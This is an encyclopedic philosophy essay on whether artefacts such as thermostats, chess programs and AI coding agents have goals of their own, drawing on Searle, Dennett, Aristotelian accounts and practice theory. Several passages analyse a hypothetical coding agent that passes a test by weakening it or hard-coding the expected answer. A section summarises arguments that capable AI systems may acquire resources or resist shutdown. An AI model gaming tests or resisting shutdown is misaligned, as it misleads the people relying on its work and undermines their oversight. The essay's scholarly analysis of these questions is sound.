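# Can artefacts have goals and realise values, or do they only take part in human practices?

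## What the question asks

Philosophers commonly define artefacts as objects "intentionally made to serve a given purpose", as Ferrario (2025) puts it in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Spoons, satellites and language models all count. In everyday speech, people also treat the purpose as the artefact's own, saying that the heating is trying to keep the house at twenty degrees, the chess program wants to trade queens, or the coding assistant decided to rewrite a file. Philosophers and social theorists disagree about whether such sentences are ever literally true. They also disagree about whether a machine can itself cook, play chess or do mathematics, or only contributes when people do these things.

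### Four cases

The simplest artefact in the dispute is a recipe book. It contributes to dinner only through the person who reads it, but it does hold information. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that a program for planning trips might have to attribute "a passive form of knowledge" to books.

A thermostat can run central heating without anyone reading it. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes a simple one that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed three beliefs to it (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these ascriptions to understand a thermostat, and that he defended them partly as a provocation. They did provoke the philosopher John Searle,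 who called the thermostat's beliefs his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the computer, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).

The chess program example comes from Dennett (1971), *Intentional Systems*. A person who plays against a good program cannot follow its calculations, and Dennett thought that even the designers of the best programs of the day could no longer predict their moves from the design. The player's best hope is to work out the most rational move, given the rules, the position and the goals of chess (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), and expect the program to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

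The last case is an AI agent, a language model with tools that carries out a task over many steps. Programmers write tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check its result against the correct one. Suppose a test is failing and a programmer tells the agent to make it pass. The agent reads the files, changes some lines, runs the test and tries again. It can succeed by repairing the code, but also by weakening the test or by writing code that returns the expected answer for this test and is useless otherwise. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, describe how such agents have moved from suggesting code to writing, merging and deploying it, and they advise teams to watch for changes to tests.

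### Three senses of "realise"

To realise an outcome is to bring it about, and people use the word for at least three different things.

An artefact can simply cause an outcome, which requires so little that a falling branch can do it. A thermostat causes a warm room, as well as a higher gas bill and a faint click.

An artefact can realise an outcome by design, meaning that its makers built it the way they did to bring about that outcome. The warm room is such an outcome, but the gas bill and the click are not.

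Or an artefact can pursue the outcome as its own. It then acts for the sake of that outcome, just as a hungry person goes to the kitchen for the sake of lunch, and an account of what its makers and users wanted would leave out the artefact's own goal.

A recipe book is among the causes of a loaf of bread if, without it, the cook would have baked something else or nothing. It also realises the loaf by design, because its author chose the quantities and the order of the steps so that a reader who followed them would end up with bread. But hardly anyone would say that the book pursues the loaf, and it does nothing if the cook loses interest halfway through. People who think no artefacts have goals and people who think some do can agree on all this, so their disagreement is mostly about whether any artefacts pursue outcomes.

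The question arises even for a thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room cools. One observer sees a rudimentary pursuit of warmth, and another sees a switch that a householder uses to pursue warmth. A coding agent told to make a test pass is a harder case, because its developers built it to carry out instructions in general, and the programmer's instruction supplied the particular end. If the agent gets a pass by weakening the test, it causes a result that the programmer did not want and the developers did not design for. This does not by itself settle whether the agent had a goal of its own, whether someone else's goal was at work, or whether none was, since a faulty thermostat also produces results that nobody wanted.

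### Goals, functions, values and practices

A goal, or end, is a state or activity for the sake of which someone or something acts. A thing can serve an end without having one, as a spoon serves a person's purpose but has none of its own.

A function is what an artefact or an organ is for, and so what it can fail to do. A thermostat with a cut wire still has the function of controlling the heat, which is why the householder calls it broken. Philosophers disagree about where functions come from. Ferrario lists accounts that trace them to the designers' intentions, to the practices and goals of users, to a component's role in a larger system (such as a spam filter's role in an email system), or to the artefact's history of selection and use. These accounts can imply different functions for the same object. If a household has propped a door open with a recipe book for ten years, holding the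 door open may be one of the book's functions on the account based on users, but not on the one based on designers. On any of these accounts, however, a recipe book can have a function without aiming at anything, so showing that an artefact has a function does not show that it has a goal.

A value is something worth promoting, protecting or respecting, such as safety, honesty or beauty. A goal, such as a burglar's, need not be worth anything, and a value may matter where nobody pursues it. The three senses of "realise" apply to values as well. A recipe that tells readers to cook chicken right through realises safety in two of these senses, because it makes dinners safer and was designed to do so. The recipe need not care about anyone's health. The same two senses apply without much argument when developers train a language model to answer honestly and it does. That the model holds honesty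 as a value of its own is a further claim.

A practice is a socially established activity with shared know-how and standards, such as cooking, chess, mathematics or software engineering. Taking part in a practice means being one of the people or things it needs to continue. Performing it means carrying it out oneself, as a practitioner. The oven, the salt and the recipe book take part in cooking, and the cook performs it. A chessboard takes part in chess, but a chess program is harder to place. It chooses the moves, and chooses them well, yet one could still regard it as elaborate equipment in an activity that people keep up.

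A programmer who deletes a failing test gets rid of the failure but does bad work by the standards of programming, and other programmers can tell her so. Whether an artificial agent that does the same has done bad work or merely malfunctioned depends on whether it was engaged in the practice of programming. Some philosophers add that certain goods, which they call internal goods, are available only to those who engage in a practice, whereas money and fame can be gained in other ways.

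### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is in a given text. Its output depends on a huge number of adjustable numerical settings. In the first phase of training, the program predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the settings to give the piece that actually came next a higher probability. The resulting program continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to be helpful. In a later phase, called post-training, the model produces answers or attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the results, and the algorithm adjusts the settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call the score a reward, but it is only a number used to adjust the settings, and the model does not collect it. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*,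 a news report on an international review of AI safety, notes that work on improving capabilities increasingly concentrates on post-training. After post-training, the model still only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add a second program that gives it a task and a list of tools. This program looks in the model's output for commands, such as opening a file or running a test, executes them, and adds the results to the text from which the model continues. The cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the second program stops it.

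### What engineers and philosophers mean by "agent"

The engineers' definition is generous. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, count as an agent anything that one can regard as taking in its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. For a robot the actuators are motors; for software they include writing files and sending network packets. One mathematical function then describes the agent's behaviour completely:

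f : P* → A

Here P* is the set of all sequences of percepts (sensory inputs), A is the set of available actions, and f assigns an action to every sequence. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's set of lecture slides based on the textbook, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. McCarthy's thermostat is a small function of this kind. If s is the temperature on the dial and t the latest reading, it selects "heat on" when t ≤ s − 1, "heat off" when t ≥ s + 1, and "no change" in between. The coding agent also fits, since it receives file contents and test results and outputs edits. The recipe book does not fit, because it has neither sensors nor actuators.

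Russell and Norvig locate the goal in a performance measure, a standard that scores the successive states of the environment and that a designer typically devises. A rational agent selects whatever action it can expect to maximise the measure, given its percepts and built-in knowledge. A poorly chosen measure can reward the wrong behaviour. In their example, if a robot vacuum cleaner is scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up, a rational robot can clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it up again. "The test passes" is a measure with the same weakness. Russell and Norvig offer the word "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after "2 + 2 =", but one would learn little about calculators by doing so.

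Many philosophers require more for agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins with a very broad sense, in which anything that brings about changes in something else is an agent, including the recipe book. It then turns to the narrower sense usual in philosophy, in which agency means performing intentional actions. The standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, closely links acting intentionally to acting for a reason. A reason in this sense has two parts, one corresponding to the agent's goal and the other to the agent's view of how to reach it. Unintentional actions depend on intentional ones. If someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar counts as something she did only because she turned on the light intentionally. On this view, if nothing the thermostat does is intentional under any description,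 it performs no actions, not even unintentional ones, and is not an agent.

According to Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist's agent has no goals of its own, because others define them from outside, whereas philosophers expect an agent to have set its own goals and deliberated about them. This contrast makes philosophers sound stricter and more united than they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the standard theory does not require conscious deliberation, and that plenty of human action, such as driving a familiar road, involves none.

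Because words like "goal" and "choose" have two meanings, people can contradict each other in words while agreeing about the facts. Suppose an engineer reports that the agent's goal was to get the test to pass and that it chose to edit the test. A philosopher replies that the system has no goals and chooses nothing. The engineer means that the system took in test results, made edits, and scored well on a measure, while the philosopher means that the system had no intention or reason of its own for the edits. Both statements could be true. Each can also mishear the other. The philosopher's denial can sound like a prediction that the system will never do anything surprising, and the engineer's report can sound like a claim about an inner life. Cheong and colleagues quote a definition from their own field under which agentic systems exhibit "goal-directed autonomy". Anyone who starts from that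 definition has already assumed that these systems have goals.

Clarifying the terms does not settle the whole dispute. McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". Searle was also talking about beliefs, but he gave the opposite answer on whether machines can have them.

### The main answers

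Some hold that artefacts serve people's ends and have none of their own, however complicated they become. A related view is that only people perform practices, while machines take part in them as equipment does. Opponents of this view reply that a system performs a practice if what it does meets the practice's standards.

Dennett counts a chess program as an intentional system if one can explain and predict its moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Realists also require the system to have the right internal states. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, cites the philosopher Christian List, who holds that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. List accepts that electronic hardware could support all three. Other philosophers think agency comes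 in degrees, and that more autonomous and adaptable systems have more of it.

On another family of views, the answer depends on whether a system has a history of learning or selection, or on whether it is alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues that even a bacterium is a minimal agent, with the goal of continuing to exist, because it maintains itself through its own metabolism. Artificial systems do not maintain themselves this way, so on this proposal they are not even minimal agents. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and a co-author have since drawn the same conclusion about current large language models.

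## The view that artefacts serve ends but have none

In the second book of the *Physics*, Aristotle separates things that exist by nature, such as animals and plants, from things that exist by craft, such as beds and cloaks. A natural thing contains a source of its own characteristic changes, so an acorn grows into an oak without anyone arranging it. A bed, as a bed, contains no such source. It creaks and eventually rots by itself, but it does so because it is wooden. Aristotle repeats the sophist Antiphon's example that if someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not another bed.

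Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, writes that growing and producing acorns belong to what an oak is, whereas giving people somewhere to sleep does not belong to what wood is. A carpenter imposes that end on the wood by making a bed, and sleepers sustain it by using the bed. Fourie adds that natural ends, as Aristotle understood them, involve no conscious aiming. So on this view, lacking a mind would not prevent the bed from having ends. It has none because its organisation comes from the carpenter's craft rather than from anything in the bed.

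The philosopher Hans Jonas used the distinction between serving a purpose and having one to argue against the cyberneticists, who attributed purposes to self-guiding machines. A thermostat, for instance, serves the householder's purpose of keeping the house warm but has no purpose of its own. If the heating fails, that is bad for the householder but not for the thermostat, because the thermostat has no point of view.

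Artefacts also change purposes very easily, which would be odd if the purposes were their own. A recipe book can become a doorstop without any change to its pages. Giving a person a new use does not by itself change what that person cares about. If a family decides that its tallest member is for reaching the top shelf, he may oblige without caring about the task.

### Derived meanings and assigned functions

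John Searle reached a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind. His central notion is intentionality, which he explains in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) as the mind's capacity to represent objects and states of affairs other than itself. Beliefs and desires both have it. Someone who wants a warm room, for example, is in a state directed at a warm room. Searle thinks intentionality is a product of biology. In his view, some animals evolved nervous systems that cause consciousness, and intentionality comes with consciousness. A person can hold a belief while thinking of something else, but Searle would not count a state that could never become conscious as a belief or a desire.

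Sentences are also about things, but only indirectly. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *speech acts and intentionality*, Searle regards the meaning of words as derived intentionality, which rests on the intrinsic intentionality (also called "original") of the mind and brain. The word "bread" in a recipe book is about bread because writers and readers use it that way.

Dennett, who rejects the distinction, gave a fair account of why people find it convincing. An encyclopedia contains information only as a device that people made for their own use. If someone put its contents into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might take the computer for a person, but it would still be a tool. A chess computer seems to have an aim of its own, since it tries to beat its opponent and even to conceal its plans. But people gave it that aim, so the aim looks as derived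 as the meaning of the encyclopedia's entries. Dennett called this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument".

Searle extended the treatment from meanings to functions. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions*, quotes his claim that functions are "never intrinsic but are always observer relative". A screwdriver has its mass and chemistry whatever anyone thinks, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. Searle held the same about hearts: a heart causes blood to circulate, but anyone who says that it is *for* circulating blood has already taken survival to be a value. Aristotle would have agreed with Searle about the screwdriver but not about the heart, whose end he located in the animal's nature.

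*Artefacts and Collective Intentionality* disputes even this, calling Searle's claim about artefacts "either false or trivial", though it grants that designers intentionally give a screwdriver its shape and that users intend what it does to the screw. "Observer" is an odd word for someone who forges a blade, and Searle's wording doesn't distinguish between makers, users and onlookers. That distinction matters a good deal for working out what the screwdriver's function is, but hardly matters for whether the screwdriver has an end of its own, since makers, users and onlookers are all people.

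### Designers' intentions and users' plans

Kroes illustrates the problem with a coin. People can and do use coins to turn screws, but a coin is not a screwdriver, as Searle admits in a footnote. So being able to drive screws and being used to do so are not enough to make an object a screwdriver. A theory of function has to distinguish an object's proper function from its occasional uses. We cannot draw that distinction from the object's physical properties, because a coin used to turn a screw also has the right ones.

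Kroes questions the obvious remedy, which is to let designers decide what an artefact's proper function is. On that view, paying is the coin's proper function because the mint designed it for paying. Kroes asks why designers' intentions should outrank those of users or producers. If they merely happen to, then the connection between what an artefact is for and how it is built is also accidental, which he finds implausible, especially from an engineer's point of view.

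The Dutch philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas explained artefact functions through use plans. A use plan is a series of actions, some of them involving the artefact, by which someone can reach a goal. To boil an egg with a kitchen timer, for example, someone puts the egg in, sets the dial and comes back when the bell rings. On their theory, designers mainly work out such plans and pass them on. An artefact's function is the capacity that the plan relies on, provided there are good grounds for thinking that the artefact has it. Designers matter because they usually supply the plan and the grounds, but a user who devises a sound new plan has also done a little designing.

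Whichever theory is right, the function comes from people's purposes. Broken artefacts might seem to challenge this, because it is unclear whose standard they fall short of. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, argues that such standards cannot always be turned into duties of designers. If a new car explodes when the driver turns the key, its maker should have built it better. But an old car that no longer starts is also a bad car, and nobody need have done anything wrong, since no one knows how to build a car that lasts for ever. "It ought to start" is not just a prediction either, since a driver who finds that the headlights have been on all night fully expects the car not to start and still thinks that it ought to.

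So some standards apply to the car rather than to anyone's conduct. These standards don't show that the car has an end, because on Vaesen's account the judgement depends on the car's intended function. If people had wanted cars only as garden ornaments, failing to start would not be a defect.

### Systems that find their own means

Unlike cars and screwdrivers, however, some AI systems at least appear to make plans. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that AI systems can identify and pursue goals and set sub-goals along the way. She thinks this sets them apart from simpler tools, but she denies that the goals belong to the systems.

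Her main example is software that monitors a person's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, the software may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the user to seek help. Its programmers need not have specified that response in advance, because the software can learn which signs call for it. But to explain why it makes sense for the software to err on the side of caution, we have to look beyond its workings to the designers' goal of getting people to seek help in time. Popa regards any intermediate goals the software sets as steps towards that goal.

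Popa is willing to call such a system an agent in a minimal sense, using a definition from Barandiaran and his colleagues. A minimal agent is distinguishable from its environment, does something by itself, and does it according to a goal or norm. Barandiaran looks for that norm in the organism itself, but Popa lets the designers supply it, so machines meet the definition. She would say that designers supply the goal even for artificial organisms that reproduced. If scientists built creatures that had offspring because this was cheaper than making each generation from scratch, the offspring would exist to further the research project.

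Popa also cites a 2019 review by Ezenkwu and Starkey, which found that most existing approaches to machine autonomy did not show systems identifying their own goals. That evidence predates today's agents, but newer evidence would not change her conclusion, because she would count any goals a system set for itself as sub-goals of the ones in its design. Her case therefore depends on her claim about who owns the top-level goal.

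Fourie discusses a kind of sub-goal that seems to threaten the whole approach. AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental goals" for aims that would help with almost any other aim, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that sufficiently capable systems would tend to adopt such aims whatever their final goals were. If artefacts only ever serve people's ends, it is hard to say whose end a system serves when it resists shutdown and no designer or user wanted it to.

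Fourie starts from the premise that AI systems are artefacts, so people impose ends on them through design, training and deployment. These artefacts are also layered. Chips are the material for a computing system, which is the material for a trained model, which is the material for a product that some institution uses. People can impose different ends at different layers, and these ends can conflict.

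The next step uses Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity, which is necessity relative to an end. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams or something like them, and if there is to be a bed, it must be stable and roughly level. Similarly, when an AI system is given a task, some conditions become necessary for success, depending on the task, how long the system pursues it and the surroundings, whether or not anyone thought of them. If training rewards long-range planning and the system then operates where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary to the task even though no designer asked for it. On this account, the system's acquisitiveness follows from the end that people imposed, and the system needs no further end of its own.

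Fourie explains other cases as accidents. Aristotle describes a man who goes to the market for some other reason and happens to meet someone who owes him money, who is also there for his own reasons. In the same way, a quirk of the training data, an unusual request and a feature of the network can combine to produce behaviour that looks purposeful but that nobody intended. Since both kinds of behaviour come from the nature of complex artefacts, Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals rather than expect to remove them like bugs. For example, developers could shorten the period over which a system plans, so that it has less need of resources or of its own survival. Fourie acknowledges that the empirical evidence on instrumental goals is still limited.

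The argument explains why a means is needed better than it explains why a system takes it. A house needs bricks, but they arrive only because a builder sees the need and orders them. Something must likewise connect the need with the behaviour when an AI system acquires resources that its task requires. Perhaps training rewarded similar behaviour, or perhaps the system itself worked out that it needed the resources. In the second case the system is doing the builder's job, and a philosopher who thinks that machines can have goals will say that this is just what pursuing a goal is. Fourie asks readers to take words like "pursuit" as functional descriptions only, which is a reasonable way to talk but assumes the point in dispute.

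The coding agent that weakened a test to get a pass does not fit easily under either of Fourie's headings. Weakening the test was not necessary, because repairing the code would also have made it pass. It was hardly an accident either, if the agent had read the test, changed the line that caused the failure and run it again to check. It looks like one of several available means, and the agent's own processing selected it.

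### Language models as cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make a more historical case for the serving view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They class large models with writing, print, library catalogues, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, and some also compress it. A market price, for example, sums up a vast number of facts about who has what and who wants it, and buyers can act on the price without knowing those facts. On this view, large models similarly summarise an enormous body of human text and pictures and let people rearrange it, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote the paper, defines a cultural technology as one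 that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, and calls language models a new form of information retrieval.

The comparison with markets is the most useful part of this argument because it shows that impressive, well-adapted results are poor evidence that the thing producing them has a goal. After a bad harvest, the price of bread goes up and people eat less of it, as if someone had planned to make the flour last until summer. But nobody planned this, and the market does not want anyone to economise. Farrell and colleagues also offer an explanation for why people think otherwise. Humans find it hard to think about large social systems and easy to think about characters, so they turn the systems into characters. They suggest that chatbots are the successors of characters such as Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

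Yet a thing can be part of a cultural technology and also have goals. A librarian helps people find what others have written, but she has goals of her own too. Farrell and colleagues therefore need their further claim, that large models lack the capacities of agents, to show that these models have no goals. People and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and form new goals. Farrell and colleagues write that large models "simply sample and generate text and images".

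This describes a model on its own better than it describes a coding agent, which runs tests and continues from their results. The agent is acting on a changing world and taking account of evidence, at least in a modest way, though it falls well short of what a crow can do. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day have the full set of capacities, since human brains have them. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on their work, uses stronger language, calling it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Asking what the number seven weighs is a category error, and better scales would not help answer it. But if artificial systems could in principle be agents, then something about large models in particular, rather than their being artificial, would have to rule agency out. How many systems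 this would exclude depends on what engineers attach to the models.

### Whether a given goal stays with the giver

Popa and Fourie, unlike Farrell and colleagues, rely on where a system's goals came from. They argue that because people gave the system its goal, the goal is theirs and not the system's. This inference plainly fails when one person gives another a goal. If a teacher sets a geometry problem and two days later one of her pupils can't stop working on it, solving it has become his goal, even though she gave it to him.

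A defender of the serving view will say that the pupil adopted the problem, and that a thermostat is unable to adopt one. This is fair, but it changes the argument. The defender is now claiming that the thermostat lacks goals because it cannot adopt any, rather than because somebody gave it one.

Popa's treatment of animals supports the same conclusion. She says that only advanced agents, such as human adults, act in pursuit of their own goals, and she emphasises the human ability to set goals. But she also allows that animals have survival and reproduction as goals, even if they cannot represent them. No animal set itself those goals. Perhaps animals differ from software in that nobody else set their goals either, so the goals cannot belong to someone else, but this is hard to maintain for sheepdogs. Shepherds breed and train them to herd for the sake of the shepherds' income. If dogs want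 anything, sheepdogs want to round up sheep, and that desire is still the dog's own even though it serves the shepherd's interests.

Dennett took the point much further in the 1980s, beginning with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When the machine accepts a coin, it enters an internal state that one might loosely translate as "this is a quarter". Sometimes a metal slug puts it into the same state. People call this a mistake only because the makers and owners wanted the machine to accept quarters. Nothing in the machine makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and slugs.

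Now someone ships the machine to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and composition as American quarters, since American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine accepts them, and in Panama the American quarter counts as a slug. The meaning of the machine's internal state has changed, although the machine itself is the same. Dennett thought that whether the machine was right to accept its first balboa depended entirely on how it got there. If the local Pepsi franchise had chosen it for its ability to detect balboas, it accepted that coin correctly. If it had arrived by mistake, its first acceptance meant nothing, though later ones might once somebody had put it to use. He thought there was nothing to discover about what the state really means beyond such facts.

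Searle could accept all of this, since it illustrates derived intentionality so well. The disagreement begins when Dennett says the same about people. In one example, a man called Jones has just arrived from Earth on a planet with animals that look exactly like horses but are not horses. When he sees one, does he wrongly believe that he is looking at a horse, or rightly believe that he is looking at one of the local animals? Dennett's opponents think that the question must have an answer, at least for a person like Jones. Dennett thinks that it may have none, just as with the first coin in Panama.

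His argument for treating the two cases alike involves a robot. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can survive until then only by hibernating in a capsule. Something has to look after the capsule until 2401, so you build a large mobile robot around it. The robot must find energy, notice danger and move out of the way. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete or ally with their robots. Since it cannot wake you for instructions, it has to make its own plans. Some of its plans could take a century or be unwise, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission. On the serving view, it has no goals of its own, because you built it to preserve you and all its other goals came from that one.

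Dennett then points out that people have a similar origin. Richard Dawkins describes living things as survival machines that natural selection built to carry genes into the future. People's hunger and fear of heights exist because they helped genes to spread, just as the robot's caution exists because it helps the sleeper. People can come to pursue other things, including things that don't help their genes, but so can the robot. If the robot's origin means that its goals are only borrowed, then people's goals are only borrowed too. Dennett accepts that human intentionality is derived in this sense but says that it is still real. Anyone who agrees can't deny that the robot has goals merely because those goals are derived.

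### What Searle and the Aristotelians can answer

Searle's best answer is that an engineer builds a robot for a purpose, but nobody built people for one. Neither genes nor natural selection has intentions, so human intentionality has nothing to derive from. Evolution produced minds as it produced stomachs. Anyone who adds that people exist *for* the sake of their genes is assigning them a function, and on Searle's account functions are assigned by observers.

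Dennett anticipated this objection. He agreed that genes lack the intelligence to design anything, and attributed design to natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing but still favours one design over another for a reason. Selection preserved hearts because they pump blood, not because of the rhythm they make. He argued that anyone who says eyes are for seeing has accepted purposes of this kind, and that there is no stable halfway position. But Searle does not need a halfway position, because he can say that the pumping explains why hearts spread, that this is ordinary cause and effect, and that we supply the "for". This account is consistent, though many biologists would dislike it.

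It also defends Searle's position in a way that undermines the argument from origins. If minds can arise by a process with no purpose and have goals in the full sense, then they have goals because of what they are now, which for Searle means having states accessible to consciousness. The engineer's purpose therefore makes no difference. A robot without such states would lack goals even if it had formed by chance, and a robot with them would presumably have goals, whoever had built it and for whatever reason.

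The Aristotelian can give a different answer, because Aristotle never said that a thing must be the origin of its own nature. An acorn gets its nature from its parent oak, but it counts as natural because the source of its growth is now within it. In the same chapter of the *Physics*, Aristotle says that human beings come from human beings, whereas beds do not come from beds. So an Aristotelian can grant that evolution made people what they are and still hold that they differ from beds.

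Dennett's robot also differs from a bed. It seeks out energy and avoids danger without help, and Popa's artificial organisms, if built, would even pass the test of producing their own kind. Fourie accepts that AI systems can have feedback loops and modify themselves, but replies that they do so within ends that people impose and maintain. That is plausible for a product that a company monitors and retrains every few months, but much less so for Dennett's robot, whose only beneficiary has been unconscious since the twenty-first century.

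Fourie could argue instead that the robot has no ends because it can drift from its maker's intentions. A horse cannot turn into a cow, because its nature limits what it can become, but an artefact has no nature that ties it to what its maker intended. On this reading, the robot that abandons its sleeper shows that it was an artefact all along. But monks who take vows of celibacy drift about as far as an organism can from what natural selection shaped it to do, and nobody concludes that they have no ends of their own. So drifting is not evidence that the robot lacks ends either.

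The serving view is still secure for spoons and drinks machines, where people's purposes and some physics explain everything that happens. But its defenders have to say what the robot lacks, and they disagree. Searle would look for consciousness, and an Aristotelian for an inner source of change. Fred Dretske, whom Dennett also criticised, told him that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was created but could acquire it by learning. An engineer might conceivably build a machine that met any of these conditions. So when a programmer tells a coding agent to make a test pass, the fact that the goal came from her does not settle whether the agent has it too.

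## Whether only people perform practices

Searle, Popa and Dennett ask whether an individual thing, such as a screwdriver, a program or a robot, has a goal of its own. Sociologists who study everyday life usually begin with an activity. They want to know what cooking or doing the laundry consists of, why it spreads or dies out, and what people and things each contribute to it. Knowing what has goals does not answer these questions. A washing machine does most of the washing, though it probably has no goals. A dog on a lead has goals of its own, such as reaching the next lamp post, but it may not be engaged in the practice of walking the dog.

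### A practice and its performances

Practice theory is a family of approaches that treat practices, rather than individual choices or large social structures, as the basic units of social life. In a much-cited 2002 definition, the German sociologist Andreas Reckwitz called a practice "a routinized type of behaviour" with several interconnected elements. Morley (2016), in *Technologies Within and Beyond Practices*, lists these as bodily activities, mental activities, things and their use, and background knowledge, which includes understanding, know-how, emotion and motivation. Anyone who makes an omelette draws on all of these. The cook beats the eggs, watches for them to set, uses a pan, knows roughly how hot it should be, and takes for granted that an omelette is suitable for a quick supper but not for a wedding.

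Elizabeth Shove, Mika Pantzar and Matt Watson, in a 2012 book, sort the elements of a practice into three kinds. In cooking an omelette, materials include the pan, the stove and even the cook's body, competences include knowing how to fold the omelette, and meanings include its being a quick supper. Practitioners are the people who connect these elements by carrying out the practice, and a practice dies when people stop connecting them. Wool and darning needles are still on sale, and plenty of people could learn the stitch, but few now see a darned sock as a sign of good housekeeping, and darning has almost disappeared.

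Shove and her colleagues also distinguish a practice, which is a lasting pattern, from each performance of it. Making an omelette on Tuesday evening is one performance of omelette-making, a practice that existed before then and will outlast the cook. The pattern guides each performance, but it survives only because people keep performing it, and their small variations gradually change it.

A carrier is someone who performs a practice and so helps keep it in existence. Shove and her colleagues write of practices "recruiting" carriers and competing for their time. This is a figure of speech, but the fate of a practice does depend on who takes it up, how faithfully they perform it and what else they could be doing. Products can change who takes it up. Morley mentions varnish and radiator fittings that manufacturers redesigned so that people without special skills could use them, which affects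 who takes up home improvement. Ready meals likewise move some of the competence of making dinner out of the kitchen.

The American philosopher Theodore Schatzki holds that a practice consists of "doings and sayings" that people perform with their bodies, while pans and stoves belong to material arrangements. Practices and arrangements are distinct but depend on each other, and together they form what he calls bundles. Shove and her colleagues treat the stove as an element of cooking, whereas Schatzki treats it as part of the kitchen in which cooking goes on. The stove does not perform the cooking on either account. Both accounts also apply to far more activities than the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's concept of a practice, which covers only certain complex, cooperative ones.

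### Things take part and people perform

Reckwitz wrote that artefacts "necessarily participate in social practices just as human beings do". Nobody can play football without a ball, for example. But he did not treat artefacts as equal to people. Maller (2025), in *Proposing a Gradient of Humanism/Non-Humanism*, quotes his reason, which is that artefacts have effects within practices only insofar as people handle them, and that artefacts' understanding is "materialized", whereas people's is embodied. Reckwitz added that the debate should continue.

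A recipe book fits this description very well. It contributes nothing to a meal until a cook reads it. It contains an understanding of bread, but only in print, and the cook has to turn that into kneading. An instruction to add flour until the dough feels right is useless to someone who has never learned, by handling dough, what that feels like.

The thermostat fits much less well, because it runs the boiler at night when nobody is handling it. Morley thinks that practice theorists have mostly pictured things as tools in someone's hands, and so have had little to say about technologies that keep working while people do something else. She draws on an older three-stage history of technology. People supply both the power and the guidance for a handsaw. In a water-driven sawmill, the river supplies the power, but a worker still guides the wood. An automated mill also regulates itself. The human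 body has less to do at each stage, although Morley warns against assuming that machines simply reduce people's work. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found that labour-saving devices in the home often brought new tasks and new standards.

One of Morley's two main cases is the "dark factory", which needs no lights or heating because no workers are routinely inside. When she wrote, a Philips factory that made electric razors in the Netherlands and a FANUC factory that made robots in Japan were reputed to run this way, though manufacturers more often automated only parts of a site. People once assembled razors by hand, and the question is whether the machines have taken over that practice or whether it has ended.

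Morley answers that it has ended. If the machines' processing involves no bodily activity, it is not in itself a practice, either for Schatzki or for Shove and her colleagues. But the machines are still connected to practices, since engineers maintain them, managers plan what they will make, designers alter the razors, and drivers collect the boxes.

Central heating, her other case, differs because people are present much of the time. They feel the warmth but are not doing any heating. Morley describes their position using distinctions from the philosopher Don Ihde. A good plumber hardly notices the spanner in her hand, which works as an extension of her arm. A broken boiler is the object of everyone's attention. A working boiler stays in the background, affecting how the evening feels without being part of what anyone is doing. The same boiler can go from the background to the centre of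 attention in a minute, so its role depends on what people are doing as well as on its construction.

Schatzki has written of "the practice of warming houses". As Morley reads him, builders, planners, plumbers, insulation fitters, energy companies and residents carry on this practice between them, and nobody carries out the whole. The boiler could be counted as part of such a large practice, but Morley prefers to keep the word "practice" for activities that their practitioners would recognise as what they are doing. She introduces the term "extended process" for a whole sequence of human activities and machine operations that serves a shared end, such as a warm house. The boiler is part of this process, but only people perform the practices that connect with it.

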